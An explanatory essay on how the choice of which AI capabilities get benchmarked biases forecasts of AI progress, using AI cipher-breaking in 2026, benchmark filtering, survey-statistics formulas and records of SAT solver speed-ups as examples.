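# Selection effects in which AI capabilities are tracked and forecast

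## What is tracked, what is not, and why it matters for forecasts

Forecasts of progress in artificial intelligence (AI) usually start from records of what AI systems could do in the past. Researchers keep such records for programming, mathematics, exam questions and some other abilities, but not for most of what people might want an AI system to do or fear that it might do. If the recorded abilities improve at a different pace from the rest, a forecast that extends the records will be wrong about AI as a whole. Statisticians call this distortion a selection effect. It arises when the choice of cases to observe depends on the quantity that the observer wants to measure. It matters for safety because companies and governments use forecasts to decide when to prepare for AI systems that could, for example, help someone build a biological weapon.

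### Historical ciphers in autumn 2026

In September and October 2026, people using general-purpose AI models solved dozens of historical ciphers, some centuries old. *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (2026), an article by the news agency AFP in The Straits Times, follows one of them, the engineer Carter Church. Church gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a coded 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals, and the model broke the cipher in six hours. Satoshi Tomokiyo, a Japanese patent engineer who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers, told AFP that AI had cracked most of the list since mid-September. Some hard ciphers remain because there is less relevant data to help AI solve them.

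In some cases the model even chose the puzzle. *GPT-6 Astra Breaks an Old Enigma Message* (Schneier, 2026) quotes an account of a user who only pointed the model to a web page of unbroken messages from Enigma, the German cipher machine. GPT-6 Astra picked the message that looked most promising, guessed that a place name occurred twice in it, wrote software to simulate the machine and search for the key, and recovered the text.

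*Claude Fable 5.1 Solves the Cyphral Distich* (Jaff, 2026) describes a similar run in August with a model from Anthropic. Jaff asked for an unsolved cipher with a checkable answer and steered the model away from the hardest ones. The model chose two lines of 32 numbers that the Scottish writer Thomas Urquhart printed in 1653. On the model's reading, the key is the book itself, which contains 32 short passages. The tenth number in a line, for example, gives the position of a word in the tenth passage, and the reader takes that word's first letter. The letters spell a rhymed prayer for King Charles II. The run took 44 minutes.

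Before this, researchers had tested AI on several related tasks. *CipherBank*, a 2025 test set, contains 2,358 decryption problems built from 262 known texts and nine encryption methods. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Cryptanalysis and Side-Channel Vulnerabilities* (2025) covers both modern ciphers and textbook ones such as Caesar and Vigenère. *Measuring LLMs’ Ability to Perform Cryptanalysis* (July 2026) has 191 tasks on modern cryptographic designs, and five leading models broke between 65% and 86% of the designs with known weaknesses.

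In *Solving Historical Ciphers with AI* (2026), Antal, Pavuk and Zajac compared two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the newer GPT-5.2, on real encrypted postcards, using typical examples from about a thousand images. GPT-5.2 transcribed handwritten cipher numbers almost correctly, while GPT-4o made many mistakes. But most of the postcards use ciphers that the researchers call trivial, and they ran the comparison once. Unsolved texts were a minority interest even among specialists. The preface to the *Proceedings of Histocrypt 2026* (2026), from the field's annual conference, counts 11 papers on AI and "only a few" on unsolved cryptograms.

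Forecasters asked about famous undeciphered texts, such as the Voynich manuscript, a fifteenth-century book in an unknown script. Metaculus' *Will the text of the Voynich manuscript be successfully translated before 2051?* stood at 36% in late 2024, with 89 people forecasting, and Manifold's *Will a decipherment of the Voynich Manuscript be scientifically recognized* gave 5% for the end of 2026. These questions are poor gauges of AI. The manuscript was still unread in October 2026, and *Not Deciphering The Voynich Manuscript* (rba, 2026) argues that it is a meaningless fabrication, in which case no codebreaker will ever read it. A question on whether someone would solve Kryptos, an encrypted sculpture outside CIA headquarters, could have resolved "yes" without any progress in AI, because two journalists found the answer to its last section in the Smithsonian archives (Scientific American,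 *How the World's Most Famous Code Was Cracked*).

There seems to have been no benchmark of AI performance on unsolved historical ciphers, and no public forecasting question about how many of them AI would solve by a given date.

Because of this gap, nobody can now say how sudden the advance was. The models of September 2026 may have been able to do something that earlier ones could not. Jaff had tried for months to get other leading models to solve an important cipher, and none produced a verified solution. In March, *Rashid* (2026) reported that language models were "far from capable" of undoing an unknown substitution cipher (one that swaps each letter for another) when the language was also unknown. Or people may not have tried before. Church told AFP that historians have more important problems and leave many such ciphers unattended, and Jaff thinks other leading models might also have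 solved Urquhart's puzzle. Unlike news stories, a yearly test on the same hundred ciphers would have distinguished improvement in the models from an increase in attempts.

This case also does not show that unmeasured abilities generally advance fast. Journalists wrote about ciphers because AI solved them, and they would not have written about an unmeasured ability that failed to improve. Choosing cases after their progress is known favours the striking ones. Tomokiyo's list is better evidence than any single success because it existed beforehand and includes the failures.

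### Terms

Eight terms recur in any careful treatment of the problem.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Something an AI system can do, described closely enough that an observer can tell whether the system did it | "Recover the text of a letter in an unknown substitution cipher, given a scan" is a capability; "be good at history" is too vague. |
| Benchmark | A fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which people use to compare AI systems | CipherBank scores every model on the same 2,358 problems. |
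| Tracked series | Repeated measurements of one capability over time, from which one can read a rate of progress | Someone gives the same 100 ciphers to the best model of each year and records how many it solves. |
| Saturation | The point at which the best systems score so near the maximum that a benchmark no longer tells them apart | Two models that both solve 99 of the 100 ciphers look equal, even if one could solve far harder ones. |
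| Target population | The whole set of capabilities about which one wants to draw a conclusion | For the question "when could AI do an archivist's job?", it is everything an archivist does. |
| Sampling frame | The actual list from which someone draws cases, which may leave out part of the target population | Tomokiyo's list can serve as a frame for unsolved ciphers, but it omits those that lie uncatalogued in archives. |
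| Inclusion probability | The chance that a given capability on the list ends up in the set to be measured | A researcher who draws 20 of 200 listed capabilities by lot gives each a chance of 0.1. |
| Coverage | The share of the target population that the list, or a set of tests, contains | If an archivist's job comprises 50 capabilities and tests exist for 10, coverage is 20%. |

Excluding capabilities entirely does more damage than giving them a low chance of selection. If a selected capability had a known one-in-ten chance of being chosen, an analyst can correct the average by giving it ten times the weight. Reweighting can't correct for a capability missing from the sampling frame, because it had no chance of selection. In AI, moreover, almost nobody selects capabilities at random. The chance that a given capability gets measured depends on a series of separate decisions by people with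 other priorities.

### From a capability to a forecast

A typical route from a capability to a published forecast, and on to a safety policy, has six steps.

1. Researchers work on the problem. Many historical ciphers failed here, for want of anyone with the time.
2. Someone builds a test. An unsolved cipher has no answer key, which is one reason to construct artificial ones, and artificial ones may be easier or harder than the real thing.
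3. Others adopt the test. A single comparison of two models, like the postcard study, becomes a tracked series only if somebody repeats it on later models.
4. Developers report scores. They may concentrate on a few prominent domains: Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) raises the possibility that makers of freely downloadable models put their limited resources into areas such as coding and neglect a long tail of other valuable ones.
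5. A forecaster writes a question. It needs a rule for deciding the outcome, and the rule can be burdensome. Manifold requires a journal publication covering at least ten consecutive pages of the Voynich manuscript, a formal acknowledgement from Yale, which owns the book, and confirmation by two independent experts.
6. A safety policy lists the capability, so that the developer must test for it and take precautions once a model has it.

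The order of the steps varies, and a policy may name a danger first and prompt someone to build the test. In any order, modest losses at each step compound. Suppose one kind of capability has a 0.9 probability of passing each of the six steps, given that it passed the one before, and another kind has a 0.7 probability. The first kind then has about a 53% chance (0.9⁶) of passing all six, and the second has about a 12% chance (0.7⁶). These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a slight preference at each step can make one kind of capability more than four times as likely as another to pass them all.

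Losing capabilities at these steps biases a forecast if the features that help a capability get through also speed up its progress. If capabilities dropped out at random, the rest would be a small but fair sample. There is good reason to suspect that such features exist. The historian Breen (2026), in *AI labs need to start funding historical research*, lists what makes a historical problem suitable for current models: experts have already identified it, the data are digital, writing code helps, and, most important, an answer can be clearly proved or disproved. A benchmark designer would look for nearly the same features. Saturation can have the opposite effect, because people soon stop using a test that every model passes, and a record of rapid progress is lost.

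### Three separate claims

Arguments about selection often run together three claims that need different evidence:

- Tracked capabilities improve faster than untracked ones.
- Forecasts that rest on tracked capabilities are too high for AI in general.
- People miss dangerous capabilities because nobody tracks them.

Even if tracked capabilities do improve faster than untracked ones, forecasts could still be accurate or even too low. Forecasters may have lowered their estimates to account for the difference, or progress everywhere may speed up after they publish. A forecast about only a tracked capability, such as next year's score on a particular programming test, needs no such adjustment.

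Forecasts could also be too high even if tracked and untracked capabilities improve at the same speed. A forecaster may take a high test score to mean that AI can do the corresponding job, when the job involves much that the test leaves out. This is a mistake in interpreting the score, so it would remain even if every capability had a benchmark.

The claim about dangerous capabilities is the most independent of the three, because it concerns particular cases and the other two concern averages. Imagine 100 untracked capabilities, of which 95 stand still and five improve twice as fast as the tracked ones. On average the untracked ones improve at a tenth of the tracked speed, so tracking exaggerates progress. But if one of the five is dangerous, the world is still about to be surprised. Conversely, the tracked capabilities might be quite unrepresentative and still include all the dangerous ones,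 because safety researchers went looking for them. Cybersecurity is a dangerous capability that is tracked, and in Epoch AI's view the benchmark results were arguably a warning before a recent incident at Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models.

To test whether tracked capabilities improve faster than untracked ones, researchers need rates of progress for both, preferably from a sample chosen in advance. To find out whether forecasts tend to be too high, they need to compare old forecasts with what happened. To measure the gaps in testing for dangerous capabilities, they need to list those capabilities without regard to which have tests, then count how many have none.

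### The main positions

One view is that selection makes progress look faster than it is. Katja Grace raised this worry in 2013 about measurements of progress in algorithms. On this view, people keep records where improvement is visible and easy to check, so trends in those records overstate progress elsewhere.

The opposing view is that a common factor drives most capabilities, so it matters little which ones people measure. The main evidence is that models that score higher on one benchmark tend to score higher on others, even in unrelated subjects. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many benchmarks into a single index, considers two explanations for this pattern. Models may have an underlying general ability, somewhat like IQ in humans. Or companies may work on each domain separately, for instance by buying training data for it, and make sure that every release improves on many domains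 at once.

How much selection effects matter depends mostly on which explanation of the correlation is right. A general ability would improve untracked capabilities along with the rest, whereas domain-by-domain work would leave them behind. The correlation cannot settle this, because it covers only capabilities that somebody chose to measure. Better evidence comes from tasks that developers are unlikely to have trained for. Epoch AI reports that models have improved at puzzles from a game it keeps secret, and that they program nearly as well in obscure programming languages as in popular ones. It adds that it is less clear how far this extends to tasks with hard-to-check answers.

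The ciphers are some evidence for the common factor, since general-purpose models solved them. The evidence is limited because codebreaking closely resembles capabilities that developers measure all the time. It rewards mathematical reasoning, programming and patience, and a correct solution is usually easy to recognize because it produces readable text. Progress in negotiating a lease or calming a frightened patient, for example, would be stronger evidence.

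The remaining position is that missing or underrating what is coming is the greater error. One argument for it is that preparing too early for a dangerous capability wastes money and effort, while preparing too late may leave no defence in place when someone first uses it. The position also rests on doubts about testing. Epoch AI points out that tests before a model's release cannot set an upper limit on what the model will do if it can get better at a task through repeated attempts afterwards. Epoch AI built a benchmark to look for such improvement, in which a model plays the same long strategy game repeatedly. As of August 2026, models had shown little or no improvement from the practice.

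## How selection changes a measured rate of progress

If 750 of 1,000 capabilities improve by 10% a year and the other 250 improve by 50%, their average rate is 20%. If researchers track one in ten of the slow capabilities and one in two of the fast ones, they have 75 slow records and 125 fast ones, which average 35%. Each record is accurate, and the overestimate comes only from which capabilities the researchers track.

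### The formula

Write r_i for the yearly rate at which capability i improves, and p_i for the chance that someone tracks it. The expected number of tracked capabilities is the sum of all the p_i, and the expected total of their rates is the sum of all the products p_i × r_i. Dividing the total by the number gives, approximately, the average that a reader of the records will find:

tracked average ≈ Σ(p_i × r_i) / Σp_i = mean(p × r) / mean(p)

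The covariance of p and r is, by definition, mean(p × r) − mean(p) × mean(r). Putting that into the line above gives

tracked average ≈ mean(r) + Cov(p, r) / mean(p)

The result is approximate because the number of tracked capabilities itself varies by chance, which matters little when there are many of them.

The term mean(r) is the true average rate over the whole target population. Cov(p, r) is the average product of each capability's difference from the average chance of a record and its difference from the average rate. It is positive if faster-improving capabilities tend to have a higher chance of a record, and negative if slower ones do. The term mean(p) is the expected share of all capabilities that people track. Because the covariance is divided by this share, the same covariance produces a larger bias when records are scarce. For the 1,000 capabilities above, the covariance is 3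 and the share is 0.2, so the bias is 3 / 0.2 = 15 points.

Survey statisticians know this formula from questionnaires that people answer only if they feel like it. Bethlehem (2009), in *Can We Make Official Statistics with Self-Selection Web Surveys?*, splits the covariance into its parts, which in the notation used here gives

bias = correlation(p, r) × SD(p) × SD(r) / mean(p)

where SD is the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread. If any of the three factors on top is zero, the bias vanishes. So even a very lopsided choice can't distort the average of capabilities that all improve at the same speed.

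The largest possible bias is SD(r) × √(1/mean(p) − 1), where r is a capability's rate of progress and p is its probability of being tracked. If people track one capability in ten, the bias can reach three standard deviations of the rates. A large number of records doesn't by itself prevent this. Bethlehem gives the example of a Dutch web survey that about 170,000 volunteers completed, roughly 1.3% of adults. Its worst-case bias is 8.61 standard deviations, compared with 0.65 for an ordinary random sample in which 70% of people respond. In the 2006 Dutch election, three polls of self-selected web panels missed the result by 1.3 to 2 seats per party on average, while a face-to-face survey of a random sample missed by 0.36. This is only one election, and the surveys differed in other ways too, but the larger errors in the self-selected panels are consistent with selection bias.

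Once people have made their choices, each capability either has a record or lacks one, and the formula becomes simpler:

bias = share untracked × (average tracked rate − average untracked rate)

If 95% of capabilities are untracked and the tracked ones improve 10 points a year faster than the rest, the records overstate the average rate of improvement by 9.5 points a year. The bias is nearly as large as the gap because so few capabilities are tracked, and adding a few more benchmarks of the usual kind would hardly reduce it. The actual gap is unknown, because nobody has measured how fast untracked capabilities improve.

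### From 19% to 55%

Nobody has rates of improvement for a full list of AI capabilities, so a realistic example has to use numbers from elsewhere. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (Singh, Triulzi and Magee, 2020) estimated rates for 1,757 groups of patented technologies, with a mean of 19.19% a year and a standard deviation of 26.25 percentage points.

Suppose that the chance of a record is proportional to the rate, so that a technology improving twice as fast is twice as likely to have one. Then p_i = c × r_i for some constant c. The covariance becomes c × Var(r), where Var(r) is the square of the standard deviation, and the mean chance becomes c × mean(r). The constant cancels:

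tracked average ≈ 19.19 + 26.25² / 19.19 = 19.19 + 35.91 ≈ 55%

The records would show a rate of 55%, nearly three times the true average of 19.19%. A forecaster who compounds the recorded rate for five years expects a ninefold improvement, while the true average gives a 2.4-fold improvement.

Strict proportionality is probably an extreme assumption. If only a quarter of the records were selected this way and the rest were chosen at random, the tracked average would be about 28%. The spread of the rates matters just as much. With a standard deviation of 5 points, even strict proportionality would raise the average only to 20.5%. Whether selection is a serious problem for AI forecasts therefore depends partly on how much the rates vary, and one cannot learn that from the tracked capabilities alone.

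### Choice by past progress

The covariance can arise in several ways, and the remedy depends on the cause. The most obvious cause is retrospective choice, in which people pick cases after seeing how much they improved. The ciphers came into the news this way.

Retrospective choice causes a further error, because a fast past is partly luck. Suppose that half the variance in past rates came from one-off events, such as a single clever idea that nobody will repeat, and that people track capabilities in proportion to past rates. Looking back, the tracked capabilities still show 55%. But only the lasting half of the variance carries forward, so from now on these same capabilities improve at about

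19.19 + (26.25² / 2) / 19.19 ≈ 37%

As a forecast, the historical record is then 18 points too high for the capabilities it includes and 36 points too high for all capabilities. Some capabilities were selected during an unusually good period, but progress has not slowed for any capability.

Statisticians call this regression to the mean. *Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives* traces the idea to Francis Galton, who found that the children of tall parents are, on average, shorter than their parents. An extreme measurement is usually partly due to chance, so the next one tends to be closer to the average. *Regressive research* describes the same problem in psychology, where experimenters select participants after the fact by a noisy score.

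### Choice by present failure

Benchmark designers often keep only the questions that current models get wrong, which delays saturation. But a model's answers vary from one try to the next, so some of the questions it missed are ones it can usually answer.

Take 1,000 questions. A model answers half of them correctly with probability 0.8 and the other half with probability 0.1. The designer runs the model once and keeps the questions it misses, then runs the same model again on what is left. The expected numbers are:

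| Questions | At the start | Missed on the first try, so kept | Right on the second try |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy for the model (0.8) | 500 | 100 | 80 |
| Hard for the model (0.1) | 500 | 450 | 45 |
| Total | 1,000 | 550 | 125 |

The model scored zero on these 550 questions by construction, and it now scores 125/550, or about 23%. Plotting the two scores as a trend would show a large improvement, even though the model has not changed.

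A stricter filter shrinks the effect. If the designer keeps only questions that the model misses twice, the score on the next run is about 13%. After five misses it is about 10%, because almost no easy questions survive and the score reflects the model's real chance of answering the hard ones. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), which introduced a set of 2,500 academic questions, reports testing each candidate question on several models and rejecting those that the models could answer. OpenAI's GPT-4o still scored 2.7% on the finished set. The paper attributes such non-zero scores to noise in the models' answers and warns that small rises near zero are not strong evidence of progress. The artefact there seems to be a few points, far less than 23, but a few points were most of what the early models scored.

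Health researchers deal with this problem by tracking a group that received no treatment. For a filtered benchmark, researchers can easily do the equivalent by running the old model again on the finished question set and measuring progress from that score instead of from zero.

Rerunning the old model does not fix comparisons between models, though. Suppose a second model has the same 45% average over all 1,000 questions as the one in the table, but an unrelated half of them are easy for it. On the 550 kept questions, the second model scores 45% and the model used as the filter scores 23%. If the second model was released a year later, the gap looks like a year of progress. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) looked for this effect in tests of language understanding and found signs that filtering lowers the filtering model's score disproportionately.

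Data on individual questions show how much the choice of questions can affect measured progress. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) gave small versions of Meta's Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 the same 2,000 multiple-choice questions, ten times each. The average score rose by only 1.6 points, from 37.0% for Llama 3 to 38.6% for Llama 3.1. Cacioli then set aside the questions that both models always got right or always got wrong, and sorted the rest by how well Llama 3 had done on them.

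| Llama 3's accuracy on the question | Questions | Reliably better in Llama 3.1 | Reliably worse in Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20% | 454 | 163 | 0 |
| 80–100% | 187 | 0 | 105 |

A tester who had kept only the questions that Llama 3 mostly missed would have reported clear progress in Llama 3.1, while one who had kept only the questions Llama 3 got right would have reported decline. Part of this pattern is mechanical, because accuracy that starts at 10% can hardly fall. But the changes are not all noise. Llama 3.1 got worse at physics and better at law, psychology and economics, while a second pair of models, from the Qwen family, showed a decline in law. These were small models, and the result may not hold for the strongest ones.

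### A common cause

Even when nobody uses progress or failure to choose which tasks to track, some other feature of a task may cause both fast progress and good records. The most likely candidate is verifiability, meaning how easily and reliably someone can check an answer. It speeds up progress because developers can train a model by rewarding correct answers only if they can tell which answers are correct.

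Suppose half of all capabilities are easy to check and improve by 40% a year, while the other half are hard to check and improve by 10% a year. Records exist for half of the capabilities that are easy to check and for one in twenty of those that are hard to check. The average improvement across all capabilities is 25% a year, but the average across those with records is (0.5 × 40 + 0.05 × 10) / 0.55, or about 37%.

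Planned choice, in which researchers fix their cases before seeing any progress, prevents them from choosing cases by past progress. It does not correct the bias from measuring only checkable tasks, so a researcher who plans to measure only those tasks still gets 40%.

Measuring the cause of the selection helps. *Dealing with nonresponse in survey sampling* (2012) distinguishes cases where the quantity of interest itself drives people's decision to respond from cases where a background variable, such as interest in the topic, explains at least part of the link between the two. In the example with checkable and uncheckable capabilities, the records within each group are representative, so an analyst can average within each group and weight the averages by the groups' true shares, which gives 25% (half of 40% plus half of 10%). If people had picked the fastest-improving capabilities within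 each group, the same correction would leave a bias.

The correction requires knowing the sizes of both groups and having at least a few records from each. Bethlehem is pessimistic about this for surveys, because variables that explain the selection well are not often available. The prospects may be a little better for AI, since one can judge without running any model whether a task is checkable. But someone would first have to list the tasks that nobody tests.

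### Biases towards slow progress

The formula also allows the bias to be downward. Suppose people track 100 capabilities, half of which improve by 60% a year and half by 10%. After a few years, the benchmarks for the fast ones saturate and people stop updating them. Averaging only the series still being updated then gives 10% a year instead of 35%. Continuing the saturated series would not help much, because a score that rises from 98% to 99% looks like stagnation even if the models are learning to do far harder things. A better average would include each series only for the years in which it could still measure improvement.

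Keeping a list of things AI cannot do has a similar effect if an editor removes every item that AI masters. AI will then score zero on the list every year, however fast it improves.

Keeping only the questions a model fails also raises the share of faulty questions. If the official answer is wrong, a model that reasons correctly will be marked wrong, so the question passes the filter. Suppose 30 of 1,000 questions have wrong answers in the key, and the model used for filtering solves 90% of the sound ones. The filter keeps 97 sound questions and all 30 faulty ones. The error rate rises from 3% to 24%, and a perfect model could score only about 76%.

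Some benchmarks do have error rates of about this size. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports a close review of 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, 16 of which had incorrect or physically impossible reference answers. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports an expert audit of six physics benchmarks that found flaws in all of them, including wrong solutions, ambiguous questions and grading mistakes. On one benchmark, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol Max averaged more than 87% on the questions that the experts kept after checking and repair, compared with a reported score of about 32% on the full set. Some of that difference may come from which questions were kept, and nobody has measured a corrected score for the full set. The paper still concludes that the flaws make models look substantially weaker than they are.

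So the same filter can exaggerate early progress because of chance misses and hide later progress because of faulty questions. Which effect is larger depends on the benchmark and the year.

The direction is just as uncertain in a neighbouring problem, the measurement of algorithmic progress. This is the improvement in AI that comes from better methods and not from more data or computing power. Researchers usually estimate it from past models, by asking how much less data or computation a later model needs for the same performance. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that developers choose how much data to use partly according to how good their methods are. In a simplified form, the relation is

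ln L = constant − β × ln D − β_year × Y − β × ε

where L is the model's prediction error, D the amount of training data and Y the year. The last letter, ε, is the part of a developer's skill that the calendar year does not explain and the statistician can't see. The rate of algorithmic progress is β_year / β.

Developers with better methods may also use more data, since skill at handling data could go along with skill at designing algorithms. A statistician would then credit the data with gains that came from the methods and underestimate the rate of progress. But developers with better methods might instead use less data because they are already ahead, and the statistician would then overestimate the rate. Whitfill simulated both cases with the real dataset sizes and dates from a 2024 study and a true rate of 45% a year. The estimated rate was 16.5% when the correlation between hidden skill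 and the logarithm of dataset size was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5.

Whitfill cautions that these magnitudes depend on how much hidden skill varies, which the simulation assumes. Experiments that hold the algorithms fixed give one hint about the real sign of the error. They put β at about 0.37, while the 2024 study found about 0.04. Taken at face value, that would mean the study overstated algorithmic progress roughly ninefold, though the study attributes the discrepancy to the scale of the models in its data. Whitfill's case concerns how much data developers choose to use, not which capabilities people track. It is still a useful warning, because two plausible accounts of the same developers give errors in opposite directions, and more data are needed to tell which is right.

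### When selection does no harm

The bias in the average does not affect forecasts about a single tracked capability, unless someone chose the test because models had recently improved sharply or done badly on it. In that case, regression to the mean distorts the test's own trend.

The view that a common factor drives most capabilities promises more, but it makes selection harmless only under a condition. Let g be the yearly growth of that factor and a_i the sensitivity of capability i to it:

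r_i = a_i × g

If every a_i is the same, every capability improves at the same rate and selection is harmless. Otherwise, putting this into the formula gives

tracked average ≈ g × [mean(a) + Cov(p, a) / mean(p)]

The bias remains, but it now comes from which sensitivities are sampled. If people mostly track the capabilities that respond strongly to better models, the records still overstate progress.

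This limits what correlations between benchmarks can show. If one capability has a sensitivity of 1 and another has a sensitivity of 0.1, they are perfectly correlated, since both rise exactly when the common factor rises, but the first improves ten times as fast. A high correlation between benchmarks is evidence for a common factor but not for equal speeds. The harmless case requires equal speeds, or at least sensitivities that are unrelated to which capabilities are tracked.

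In the one-factor case, the common growth g multiplies the whole expression, so if g doubles, the tracked average doubles too. Biased records can therefore still show by what percentage progress has sped up, as long as the sensitivities and the way people choose what to track stay the same. With AI benchmarks, the choice of what to track changes because people keep retiring old tests and writing new ones.

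Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, fitted a model of this kind to 1,324 scores of 179 AI models on 38 benchmarks. It is the method behind Epoch AI's index. Each AI model m gets a single capability number C_m, and each benchmark b gets a difficulty D_b and a slope α_b:

score = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. The slope α_b has the same role as a_i. Among the leading models, C rose by about 0.55 a year. At that rate, a score of 50% rises in a year to about 63% on a benchmark with a slope of 1, and to 90% on one with a slope of 4.

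A single number predicted scores fairly well, explaining on average 71% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 25 scores. However, Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one with images, where several of Google's Gemini models did better than predicted. Ho and colleagues note that their benchmarks probably lean towards mathematics and reasoning. The fit therefore can't show what slope an untested capability would have.

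### The problem of units

The formula treats all the r_i as amounts of the same thing, which is doubtful for benchmark scores. Suppose that in one year the best programming score rises from 20% to 40%, and the best translation score from 90% to 95%. It is unclear which capability improved faster.

| Way of measuring the change | Programming, 20% to 40% | Translation, 90% to 95% | Faster |
|---|---|---|---|
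| Points gained | 20 | 5 | Programming |
| Growth of the score | 100% | 6% | Programming |
| Fall in the failure rate | 25% | 50% | Translation |
| Rise in log-odds (the scale of the S-shaped curve) | 0.98 | 0.75 | Programming |

All four measures are legitimate. A user who has to correct every mistake by hand would care most about failures, and for that user translation improved faster. The scores also depend on which questions the designers include. The same improvement in models will raise next year's score sharply if a designer adds a hundred questions just beyond current models, but hardly at all if the new questions are far beyond them.

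Combining many benchmarks does not remove this problem. In the model that Ho and colleagues use, multiplying every slope by a number and dividing every capability and difficulty by the same number leaves all the predicted scores unchanged. They therefore fix the unit by convention, giving one old benchmark a slope of 1 and a difficulty of zero. The assumption that every benchmark follows the same S-shaped curve matters more, because it determines which gaps between models count as equal. A different curve might fit about as well but change how much progress some years show relative to others.

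One example is the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that an AI system completes with a stated success rate, usually 50%. Ho and colleagues found that their capability number closely tracks the logarithm of the time horizon. A steady rise of 0.55 a year on their scale corresponds to the time horizon growing about 7.6-fold a year. Because the same progress can be linear in one unit and exponential in another, a forecaster who compares "steady" progress in one domain with "exponential" progress in another may be seeing only a difference in units.

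A claim that tracked capabilities improve faster than untracked ones requires a unit that means the same in both groups. One possible unit is the number of years between the first system that matched a beginner at a capability and the first that matched an expert. This number does not depend on how anyone scales the scores, although it does depend on who counts as an expert. Cost and running time are also possible units. A program that solves the same problem on the same computer in half the time is twice as fast, whatever the problem is about.

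## Solver progress in chosen examples and in planned tests

Operations research has also measured its progress by running time for decades. The field studies how to plan and schedule well, and its main tools are solvers, programs that take any problem of a certain type and search for the best answer. Some measurements of solver progress come from examples that people picked because they had improved, while others come from test sets that people assembled for other reasons. Comparing the two gives a rough idea of how much picking the examples affects the measured progress.

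Three types of problem come up repeatedly. The first is Boolean satisfiability, or SAT, in which a program gets a list of conditions on true-or-false variables, such as "A or B" and "not A or C". It must find values that satisfy all the conditions or show that no such values exist. Engineers use SAT solvers for tasks such as checking chip designs for errors.

In linear programming, a solver chooses quantities, such as how many litres of each fuel a refinery should make, to maximize profit or minimize cost within set limits. Doubling a quantity must double its effect on the profit or cost and the amount it counts toward each limit. Mixed integer programming adds the requirement that some quantities be whole numbers, as when a company decides how many trucks to buy or whether to open a factory. This is usually much harder, because rounding the best fractional answer may break a limit or miss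 the best whole-number answer, so the solver has to search through many combinations.

Companies have long had a reason to pay for faster solvers. *A Brief History of Linear and Mixed-Integer Programming Computation* (Bixby, 2012) reports that the first serious linear program took 120 working days to solve by hand, and that oil companies were using computers for such problems by about 1960. Vendors later competed to sell the fastest solver. According to *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), the record of solver progress is long partly because commercial solvers come in distinct releases, so a researcher can run an old and a new one on the same computer.

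### Grace's rules for reading the records

Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, gathered such records for SAT, game playing, factoring, physics simulations, operations research and machine learning. Grace worried that the algorithms people report on may be the ones with unusually fast progress, or unusually slow progress, and suggested some precautions:

- Ask what the author of a report wanted to show.
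- Trust a competition more than a retrospective account, because the organizers plan it before anyone knows the results.
- Trust a problem that people singled out early more than one they picked after it had improved.
- Treat many of the estimates as optimistic and not as typical.

A 2004 report on large scientific simulations has graphs that show better software adding about as much speed as better hardware. Grace asks about the writers' motives, because they wanted support for such projects and probably chose simulations that had improved.

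Grace considers the existence of a benchmark a more ambiguous sign, though she thinks it could still bias the results a lot. Easily measured qualities may improve faster than vague ones, particularly if developers use the measure as a target. For example, testing voice recognition in one setting is easier than finding out how many settings it works in, but users may care more about the latter.

Grace also thinks that a skewed sample can be useful. A trend that holds across a wide range of problems probably continues outside that range, and a sample of fast improvers shows how fast progress can be. Someone who wants to know whether a dangerous capability could appear within two years may need the high end more than the average. But the sample shows the high end only if it includes the fastest cases, and the historical ciphers had no tracked series before AI models solved them.

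### Satisfiability

The SAT competition comes closest to what Grace recommends. Since 2002 its organizers have run rival solvers on the same problems every year or two and published detailed running times. Grace used the competitions of 2007, 2009 and 2011. Most problems changed from one competition to the next, but 189 industrial and handcrafted problems that at least one solver could finish appeared in two consecutive competitions.

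For each of these problems, Grace divided the best time in the later competition by the best time in the earlier one. The average was 0.65, so solving times fell by 35% over two years, or 19% per year, with the largest reductions on the slowest problems. Times fell by 13% a year from 2007 to 2009 and by 36% a year from 2009 to 2011.

| Best time in the earlier competition | Problems | Reduction in time per year |
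|---|---|---|
| Under 1 second | 20 | 9% |
| 1 to 100 seconds | 59 | 14% |
| Over 100 seconds | 110 | 24% |

The SAT researcher João Marques-Silva collected examples that illustrate how fast solvers had improved. Solving one of them took 1,805 seconds in 1994 and 0.01 seconds in 2001, a reduction of about 82% a year.

The gap between 19% and 82% is not a clean measure of the selection effect, partly because the two figures cover years that don't overlap. *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* (2020) dates the rise of today's dominant method, conflict-driven clause learning, to the late 1990s. When a solver using this method reaches a dead end, it identifies the choices that caused it and avoids repeating them. Marques-Silva's examples span the method's rise, while the competitions came after it.

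The example's history fits this explanation. Most of its high rate of improvement comes from the two years between 1994 and 1996, when its time fell from 1,805 seconds to 0.11 seconds. The time then took five more years to reach 0.01 seconds, falling by about 38% a year, which is close to the competition's figure for 2009 to 2011. The 38% is rough because 0.01 seconds is about the shortest time the table can show.

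Faster hardware may also account for part of the gain, because Grace could not tell which computers Marques-Silva's times came from. The competition used the same processors in 2007 and 2009 but newer ones with more memory in 2011. Grace doubts that the upgrade explains the whole difference between the two periods. *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* separated the effects of hardware and algorithms by running 20-year-old solvers on new computers and new solvers on 20-year-old computers. In that test, algorithms contributed at least as much as hardware.

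Grace's calculation also makes progress in the competition look slower than it was. The averages leave out any problem that no solver could finish in one of the two years, so a problem that went from impossible to easy doesn't count. Several of Marques-Silva's examples made that jump, including one that took more than 3,000 seconds in 1994 and 0.01 seconds in 1996.

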